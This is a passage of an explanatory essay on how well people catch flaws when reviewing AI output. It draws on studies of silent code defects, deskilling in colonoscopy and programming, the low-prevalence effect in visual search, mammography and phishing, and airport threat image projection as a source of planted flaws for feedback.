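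One task shows why the choice of test matters. The agent had to write code that added up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero.

Participants resolved 10 defects in 36 attempts, then 18 in 35. These numbers are small, and the study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

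Participants also met one obvious failure in each round, when the agent's code failed the supplied checks and a comment explained the problem. When the next task contained a silent defect, they resolved it in 12 of 24 attempts (50%). When they completed one task with correct code in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect. This matches what some users told them in earlier interviews, including one who recalled that an AI system's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

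The drop from 50% to 9% may be largely chance. The 9% comes from only 11 attempts, all by the same six people. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the obvious failure in a round. If extra care simply wears off after a success, those six people should also have resolved about 39%. The paper's overall figure for silent defects that followed an obvious failure also implies one more success than the two groups contain. If that success belonged to the smaller group, the 9% would become 18%. The researchers found that differences in task difficulty did not explain the gap, but they too regard the finding as suggestive.

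Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Self-described beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. If reviewers need to know the underlying work well, their ability to catch errors may depend on whether they still practise that work once an AI system does most of it.

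### Does AI assistance take away the practice?

The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now help detect them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

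The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors, reports that four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then decided at random which colonoscopies would use it. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In a model that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of a detection were 31% lower after the introduction. The study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies by experienced doctors, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

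This evidence is important because it comes from real patients and a task in which a miss can be fatal. But it is a before-and-after comparison with no centre that continued without AI, so other changes at the four centres could have contributed to the result. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, so it doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors caught. Nobody knows how many they missed in either period.

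Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers' explanation, quoted in Scientific American, is that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without AI. In that case, they would need help staying attentive more than retraining. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

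Beginners have more to lose, since they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 software developers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks. One group had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

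The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on the questions about finding errors, which most resemble a reviewer's work.

Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that many of these errors were specific to Trio. An error message gives programmers fast, specific feedback on their own work, much like an entry in a Personal Software Process defect log. Programmers who ask an assistant for working code see far fewer of these messages.

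How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who kept returning to it to fix errors averaged 24%. Participants who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand that code had the highest average, 86%. These figures show that people can use the assistant and still score well, but not that their approach caused their scores. Participants chose their own approach, and those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions. The groups were also small, since the AI group of about 26 people split into six patterns of use.

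The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up with further practice. Records of people's ordinary practice might help answer these questions, but they are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently, in a way consistent with AI assistance, but also that its tests do not establish AI as the cause.

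### Four weeks of checking news with a chatbot

An AI assistant could in principle give people practice instead of removing it, by telling them when they are wrong and explaining why. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested something close to this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

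The chatbot raised participants' accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points, but it did not make them better at judging other items. Their accuracy on new items immediately after the discussions was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, but this change was not statistically significant (confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7).

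Nearly all of the decline after the discussions came from the fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants had therefore become worse at telling fake from real, because simply becoming more willing to believe what they saw would also have raised their accuracy on real items.

It is far from certain that the chatbot caused this. No group did the same task without it, so boredom or tiredness could explain the drop, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue. The three sessions also used only 49 news items in total, so accuracy could have fallen because the fakes in the last session happened to be harder. The recovery between sessions suggests that the decline was more likely temporary than lasting.

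The finding that participants did not improve is easier to believe, but also less surprising. By the start of the last session, they had discussed only eight items with the chatbot, whereas participants in the Czech experiment received feedback on 17 pairs and the airport screeners on about 2,000 images. The researchers had also removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants got no practice in catching AI errors.

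Participants' reports of their own learning were unreliable. Eighteen of them began as sceptics and came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes, although accuracy in the group as a whole had not improved. The chatbot's guiding questions may have helped. When it asked them, people tended to be better at spotting fakes without help afterwards, although they were slightly less accurate during the discussion. But the researchers looked at many conversational habits, and a few are likely to correlate with later accuracy by chance.

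### A theory of learning from checks

A possible common explanation for these results is that people learn to judge from the checks they make themselves, and a reliable assistant gives them less reason to check. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea, which nobody has yet tested on people.

In the model, a person sees an AI assistant's verdict and judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. After each judgment, the person reads a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. In Trattner's example, the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial tested it on trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgment. A person who copies the assistant's verdict may remember the answer about the drink, while one who asks whether the trial studied the right people has practised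 a rule that applies to many other claims.

In the model, people start with what they have heard about the assistant and adjust it as they see whether its verdicts are right:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + right verdicts seen) / (κ + all verdicts seen)

People give the initial statement of the assistant's reliability the weight of κ verdicts. If κ is 10, someone who is told that the assistant is right 80% of the time and then sees 24 right verdicts in a row will estimate its reliability at 32/34, or 94%. The more reliable the assistant seems, the less often people check the evidence, unless they cannot complete the task by copying. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule, even if they reach the wrong conclusion, because the explanation then corrects them. Reading the explanation without checking first strengthens the memory much less. The memory fades with time,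 but more slowly if the practice is spread out.

People could therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know to be fallible. Trattner simulated 24 practice claims over three weekly sessions, followed by a test without the assistant 90 days later. The table shows the typical results.

| Practice with the assistant | Claims checked | Gain on the later test |
|---|---|---|
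| Always right, and people know it | 16% | (baseline) |
| Always right, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Sometimes wrong, and people know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The order of these gains follows from the model's assumptions, and their size depends on values that Trattner had to guess, so the table is not evidence that people learn this way. Some experiments fit the idea. Trattner cites one in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In other experiments, people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

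Shen and Tamkin's results also fit, since participants who questioned the assistant's code did well on the quiz even though they had not written the code. The news experiment fits less well, because its participants judged every item themselves before hearing from the chatbot, which is a kind of check, and still did not improve. Eight items may have been too few, or the chatbot's arguments may have applied only to the story at hand, without teaching a rule that would help with the next one.

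Trattner considers the riskiest assumption to be that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. Besides prompting checks, doubt might make people examine the evidence more closely or read the explanation more carefully. An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone a task that requires a check and warning only some of them that the assistant makes mistakes. If the warning still improved later judgment, doubt would do more than prompt checks. The experiment would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a difference as small as two percentage points, ten times as many as Shen and Tamkin had altogether.

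Even if the theory is right, it applies only when people get a correct explanation after every judgment. Trattner says it does not cover the daily use of an assistant whose errors go unnoticed. People may learn much less from checking there, because they can misread what they find. In five attempts in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a programmer ran a test that exposed the defect, did not see what the result meant and handed in the faulty code. A programmer who did the same at work, and never heard about the defect, could become more convinced that the agent's code was sound.

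## What happens to learning when flaws are rare?

Half of the AI answers in Li and Steyvers's experiment were wrong, and half of the bags in the Zurich tests contained a bomb. Reviewers at work seldom see so many flaws. About 5 in 1,000 screening mammograms come from a woman with cancer, and a good AI system may make serious errors less often than that. When flaws are rare, people decide differently and usually miss a larger share of them. They also have very few flaws to learn from.

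### People miss more when there is less to find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect in a 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of bags, and the miss rate again rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%.

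Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got similar results when people searched for a tool among photographs of everyday objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when prevalence was 50%, 19% when it was 10%, and 31% when it was 2%.

When flaws are rare, most of the change appears to be in the decision threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while discrimination showed no reliable change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because the shifts were larger in small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included. Professionals did not differ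 reliably from novices.

Besides becoming stricter about what they report, people stop looking sooner. Someone inspecting a crowded image examines one part after another, and gives up earlier when the search usually finds nothing. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), most misses happen because the searcher never inspected the target. A stricter threshold and a shorter search need different remedies, because telling people to report anything doubtful will not help them with a flaw they never looked at.

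### How strict should a reviewer be?

Some of this shift is sensible. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that nobody should spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis. Signal detection theory makes the point exact. A reviewer keeps the total cost of errors as low as possible by flagging an item only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

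β = (share of sound items / share of flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first ratio is the odds against a flaw. If the bell curves for flawed and sound items have equal widths, the best position for the threshold is

c = ln(β) / d′

The table applies these formulas to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, who could catch 80% of flaws at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
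|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.17 | 13% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 0.75 | 62% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |

At 1% prevalence, a reviewer whose strict threshold catches only 13% of flaws makes about nine errors in 1,000 items, nearly all of them misses. With the threshold at 0, the same reviewer would make about 145 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. The strict threshold gives far more correct answers, although passing every item unread would produce only ten errors. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the strict threshold leads to about three times as much harm as a threshold of 0.

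When every error counts the same, as in many experiments, people are right to require more evidence of a flaw as flaws become rarer. Whether they require too much at work depends on how serious a miss is there. A high miss rate when flaws are rare is therefore not by itself evidence that their standard is wrong.

### Accurate feedback can make people stricter

In experiments, feedback tends to make the prevalence effect worse, even though it tells people when they have missed something.

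In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people online to judge whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but after that only 10% did, and participants weren't told about the change. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after each dot and once without. Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, but called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

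A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback round first did not become more willing to flag when the feedback stopped.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people attend to different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "blue" less often than before, and may suspect that they have become too strict. With feedback, they see their errors, and at low prevalence most of these are false alarms. For example, a reviewer who judges 1,000 items might catch 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. If half the items are flawed, feedback will show 100 misses and 50 false alarms. If 1% are flawed, it will show two misses and 99 false alarms, so the obvious lesson is to flag less.

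The same thing seems to happen when people have to search for the target. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. Among the 98 who received no feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search times, but false alarms rose when targets were rare.

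Experts are affected too. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 professionals who examine blood. The task was to recognise blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, c rose from about 0 to 0.55 for the novices and to 0.27 for the professionals, as estimated by the study's statistical model. Without feedback, c barely changed in either group.

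The professionals had a d′ of about 1.6, so the formula above gives a best c of 0.86 if both kinds of error are equally bad. They had moved only about a third of the way there. They may have been slow to learn the new prevalence, or they may have thought that missing a leukaemia was worse than a false alarm.

Feedback did not improve discrimination in either group in this experiment, although a few hundred cells is not much practice and the novices had already trained with feedback on easier cells. Novices who had the feedback first stayed strict after it stopped, with a c of 0.89, even though half of the cells were blasts again. At their typical d′ of about 0.8, they would have caught only about three in ten blasts.

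Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every decision was associated with an additional shift in the threshold of about one standard deviation (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). This comparison is weak on its own because the interval is wide, studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, and the result was one of only two significant ones in 24 tests. But it agrees with the experiments that switched feedback on and off, which are better evidence. Summaries of results after a block of trials had no reliable effect on the threshold, but all six estimates for them came from one publication.

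Feedback probably has this effect because it shows people how rare the targets are. People who already know the prevalence show the effect without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback but told them how common targets would be, and the prevalence effect still appeared. If feedback only marks answers as wrong, a missed cancer counts the same as an unnecessary recall. A reviewer who gets this feedback thousands of times learns the threshold that minimises the number of errors, but the employer presumably wants the one that minimises harm.

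Employers could correct this by making misses count for more in the score. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, achieved a similar effect by telling participants in a mammogram task that they had missed more cancers than they really had. The participants then flagged too readily. Radiologists would probably find out if a hospital did this for long, and would then stop believing the figures. Rewards don't require deception, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that they reduce the low prevalence effect.

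### Rare attacks and rare cancers

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the prevalence effect on email. Participants handled 300 messages in simulated clerical work, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Each participant in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about any one person. Still, the result fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that people who trained on more phishing became more willing to flag emails.

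Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a better filter makes attacks rarer and so makes people worse at catching the ones that remain. The same could happen to people who review the output of an improving AI system. This isn't an argument against filters or better AI systems, because if a filter cuts the share of attacks from 20% to 1%, people would have to miss 20 times as large a share of them for as many to get through as before. But the human check becomes less valuable, and an employer may still be counting on it to catch the same share of attacks as it used to.

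In an unusually realistic radiology study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nobody reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

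| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. As in the experiments with volunteers, the threshold was stricter when cases were rare, which here meant in the clinic. The radiologists also seem to have been worse there at telling cases with cancer from cases without, which would fit a shorter search. But with only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ (calculated here from the published rates) could easily be due to chance.

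The settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. That is reasonable, but radiologists in a clinic may also have had more interruptions and less time. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no effect on radiologists' area under the ROC curve. The two results are compatible, because a change of threshold does not change that area. When Gur's group reanalysed the data, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

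A particular kind of flaw can be much rarer than flaws in general. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This gap probably reflects both a reluctance to report rare things and unfamiliarity, since players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Some of those items may also have been harder to see.

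### Remedies that leave flaws rare

Making hasty searchers slow down has not helped them find more targets. In one of the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, participants who were warned whenever they answered too fast took longer but missed just as many targets. Peltier and Becker suspect that the participants decided as early as before and then waited to answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the other remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including letting two people search together. The only one that raised the catch rate was short bursts of practice in which targets were common, and it also raised false alarms.

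Letting people correct their answers looks more useful. Half of the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to change their previous answer. When 2% of trials contained a tool, these participants missed 27% of the tools at first but only 10% after corrections, and false alarms stayed extremely rare. They had evidently seen many of the tools they missed and pressed "absent" out of habit.

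This result also shows that d′ can mislead. Among participants who could not correct themselves, d′ was about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, so according to the formulas, the whole increase in misses came from a stricter threshold. But the corrections other participants made show that many such misses were slips of the finger.

The experiment had only ten people in each group, so it could have missed a prevalence effect that remained after the corrections. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later published *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. The remedy also suits fast work better than slow work. A radiologist who spends a minute on an image is less likely to press the wrong key than someone who approves AI-written messages every few seconds. For the person approving messages, a short delay before each approval takes effect might be worthwhile.

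*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked participants to point out whichever item looked most like a target on every trial, instead of saying whether a target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, normal instructions produced a strong prevalence effect, and the researchers could not detect one under the new instructions. The strategy required no training. It may work because people can no longer answer "nothing here," so they have to compare the items before they can finish.

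A code reviewer could similarly name the line most likely to be wrong in every program, including the good ones. But somebody would still have to decide whether that line is actually wrong, and the threshold for deciding that it is could become just as strict as before.

Peltier and Becker tried to prevent incomplete searches by showing people where they had already looked. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so in principle it could work however rare the flaws were. They ran four experiments in which 10% of the pictures contained a target, either the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd or a T among Ls.

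| How the picture showed the search so far | Target | Catch rate without it | Catch rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey areas cleared when looked at | Waldo | 65.3% | 75.5% |
| Areas turned grey after being looked at | Waldo | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| Grey areas cleared automatically, in reading order | Waldo | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Areas turned grey after being looked at | T | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| Grey areas cleared when looked at | T | 34.7% | 36.9% |

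The first version improved accuracy, two others reduced it, and the last two made no clear difference. People whose screen greyed out the areas they had visited rarely went back to them, so if they overlooked Waldo once, they were unlikely to find him. Peltier and Becker conclude that this kind of feedback is unlikely to be effective. A checklist that shows which parts of a document someone has ticked off might also discourage second looks.

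### A few flaws a year

Even a reviewer with an ideal threshold needs flaws to learn from. The mammography researcher Diana Miglioretti told Yee in *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* that American radiologists must read at least 480 mammograms a year, while specialists elsewhere read 2,500 to 5,000. At 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a radiologist would see 25 cancers a year by reading 5,000 mammograms, but only 2.4 by reading 480.

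Reviewers of AI output could be in the same position despite handling far more items. Suppose, for illustration, that someone checks 50 outputs on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 a year, and that one output in 5,000 has a serious flaw. That person would see 2.5 serious flaws a year on average, and none in about one year out of twelve.

It would take a very long time to find out whether such a reviewer was improving. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flaws needed in each of two periods is

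n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

or about 200 before the training and 200 after it.

| Reviewer | Items per year | Flaws met per year | Flaws missed per year, at an 80% catch rate | Years to meet 200 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, high volume | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Radiologist, American minimum | 480 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 83 |
| Reviewer of AI output (illustrative) | 12,500 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 80 |

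The last two reviewers would need about 80 years in each period. They also couldn't learn much from their own misses, because they would discover only about one every two years, even if they learned every outcome immediately. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes, as many as the reviewer of AI output would see in ten years. The Zurich screeners saw roughly 1,000 images of bombs in six months.

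Some kinds of flaw are even rarer. Mitroff and Biggs report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue that can indicate cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see it at most two or three times in that year, and one who reads 480 a year might see it once in four years.

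Reviewers can pool their experience. Forty people who each encounter 2.5 flaws a year encounter 100 in total, so a shared record of misses would give everyone dozens of examples to study. Two years would be enough to measure the team's catch rate, but no one could tell from that rate which members were improving. Reading about a colleague's miss is also less like practice than making the judgment oneself, although the programmers in the earlier studies of code review seemed to benefit from seeing how others had repaired real vulnerabilities.

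Sound items, however, are always plentiful, and people can learn from them too. New radiologists raised fewer false alarms with each year of practice. An employer could also measure such a change quickly. About three months of reviews before the change and three months after would be enough to show that the false alarm rate of the reviewer of AI output had fallen from 10% to 8%.

But an employer who can measure only false alarms could mistake a stricter threshold for learning. This reviewer might start with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, learn nothing about flaws, and become stricter about what to flag until the false alarm rate is 5%. The catch rate would then fall to 68%. Over a year, the employer would count about 625 fewer false alarms, and the average number of catches would fall from 2 to 1.7.

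## Can planted flaws supply the missing feedback?

An employer can plant known flaws in the work and tell reviewers at once whether they caught them, instead of waiting for rare flaws to turn up. The reviewer of AI output who checks 12,500 items a year meets 2.5 serious flaws. If one output in 50 contained a planted flaw, the same person would meet another 250 a year and promptly learn whether they had caught each one. Detecting a rise in this reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 90% would then take about ten months of reviews before the training and ten months after it, instead of 80 years for each period.

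Many airports plant images of weapons in their X-ray screening. They do it mainly to measure how well their staff perform, so the best evidence on whether planted flaws also help people find real ones comes from laboratory studies.

### A burst of common targets

In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe's group, practice bursts of this kind raised both catches and false alarms. Volunteers searched bags for rare guns and knives without feedback. Halfway through, they did a short block of trials in which half the bags held a weapon. After each answer in that block, the image stayed on the screen with any weapon circled in red, and a message showed whether the volunteer had found it. The benefit carried over to the rare-target trials that followed.

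Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect to the volunteers' expectations. The volunteers got feedback only during the burst, so they used the burst to judge how common weapons were and carried that impression into the later trials. If this is right, the benefit should fade once people start to learn the outcomes of their ordinary work, because they would then see how rare the targets are.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported a test of the burst on 125 newly trained American airport officers, who searched simulated bags. The officers also missed more threats when threats were rare, and after a burst with feedback they were more willing to flag bags in the next block of rare-target trials. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes this only as some evidence that the method is useful at airports. That caution seems right, because every officer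 went through the burst, so extra practice could explain part of the gain. The effect also may not last for a whole shift, since the test showed it only over one block of trials.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The students did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they also did a burst of 50 trials with feedback, half of which contained a T. In another, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among the ordinary ones, all with a T and feedback. Both methods raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials by similar amounts. Scattering would suit most workplaces better, since nobody has to stop work for a training session and the employer gets a continuous record.

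The size of the benefit is clearest in two later experiments with scattered targets, in which students looked for either a T or an O. Catch rates on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other, so students missed roughly a fifth fewer targets. Each comparison covers a single experiment, so neither shows how long the gain would last.

This required many planted targets. In the first experiment, the scattered trials contained twice as many Ts as the ordinary trials and raised the overall prevalence from 10% to 25%. A clinic that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms would have to add about 330 cancer cases to every 1,000 real mammograms to reach the same 25%.

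### Is it the feedback that helps?

Planting flaws makes them more common and allows reviewers to be told whether they caught them. Becker and colleagues separated these two effects by giving 43 students feedback on the planted targets and 38 students no feedback. Catch rates rose in both groups, and the gain did not differ reliably between them. The main benefit therefore seems to come from encountering more targets.

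Students with feedback caught more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%, and Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback helps too. But these averages include the block without planted targets, where nobody got feedback, and the gap between the groups was not reliably larger in the block with planted targets. The feedback group may simply have been better at the task. Only that group showed a gain for the letter that the researchers seldom planted, and the gain was significant only by a one-sided test.

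Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss. A reviewer who misses a planted flaw and is never told about it learns nothing from it, not even that flaws are common. Without feedback, students missed about 30% of the planted targets.

It is harder to say whether the students became better at telling targets from other letters or just more willing to report them. False alarms did not increase, which suggests better discrimination, but they were so rare that an increase would be easy to miss. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a lower threshold for reporting targets could by itself raise the catch rate from 68.7% to 74.4% while raising the false alarm rate only to about 1.5%, less than one extra false alarm per student.

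Eye tracking gives better evidence. With planted targets, the share of targets students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not reliably change. They inspected about as many items as before (16.8 of the 24, against 16.5) before deciding that nothing was there. But for roughly the first dozen glances, they favoured letters that resembled the target the researchers planted most often. They had learned where to look first, which improved their search, but only for that target.

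### Telling people they missed something they didn't

An easier way to make flaws seem common is to tell people falsely that they have missed some. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark, Sandry and colleagues told some participants that they had missed targets in pictures that contained none. These participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, as expected from a lower threshold.

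Schwark and colleagues think people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. In symbols, they settle on a threshold at which

prevalence × (1 − catch rate) = (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, this gives a catch rate of 86% when half the items contain a flaw. At a prevalence of 1%, the catch rate falls to about 36%, and the reviewer makes about six misses and six false alarms in 1,000 items. If the employer then reports ten invented misses in every 1,000 items, the reviewer has to flag more items to restore the balance. With the same ability to discriminate, the reviewer now catches 48% of the flaws and raises about 15 false alarms.

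An experimenter can explain the deception afterwards, but an employer who did so would lose the effect. The lie can also do damage. A reviewer told that a sound item was flawed may search it for the reason and start to distrust a harmless feature. In a hospital, patients would have further tests because of errors nobody had made, and the invented misses might end up in a doctor's record. Planted flaws avoid most of this because the reviewer's errors are real. Staff can know that the employer plants flaws, as long as they do not know which items contain them.

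### How airports plant weapons in bags

Threat image projection works on this principle. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at a European airport from 2015 to 2019.

For each of its two types of X-ray machine, the airport had a library of about 1,000 X-ray pictures of prohibited objects. Most were of bombs, and the rest were of guns, knives and other objects, with every object shown from four angles. As passengers' bags went through the machine, software chose 2.9% of them at random and merged a picture from the library with the image of each chosen bag. The usual range is 1% to 4%.

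A screener who suspected a prohibited object pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener inspected the image again without it. Otherwise, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosive traces. The system recorded each projected object as caught or missed, and airports often add up these records every six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their results.

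The average screener saw 345 projected objects in six months, far more than the number of cancers a radiologist sees. At that rate, about four months of data from before a change and about four months from after it are enough to detect an improvement in one person's catch rate from 80% to 90%, if the pictures stay equally difficult.

### Do screeners find more real threats?

Far less is known about whether projection improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But an airport that adopts a new system may also be improving its training and equipment, so the comparison is weak evidence that the projections caused the rise. Better evidence is hard to get because the system's performance data are classified.

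At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate for projected objects rose over the four years, passing 90% towards the end. Screeners may have improved through training or experience, or the airport may have chosen its staff more carefully. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, but a screener who saw 690 pictures a year from two such libraries would see the average object more than once a year.

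A third possibility is that screeners became more willing to press the button. The records contain no usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for forgotten water bottles and laptops. A system that punishes low catch rates and does not count false alarms gives screeners a reason to lower their threshold. Some airports project images of whole prepared bags instead of single objects, so they can include harmless bags and measure false alarms as well.

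Hospitals have less experience with planted cases. Evans and colleagues used planted mammograms to measure misses rather than to give radiologists feedback, and Wolfe reports that his group had not had the chance to try a practice burst in radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that catch trials (planted cases with a known answer) did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because a second reader can raise the catch rate considerably, so planted cases might still help a radiologist who reads alone.

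### How good a measure is it?

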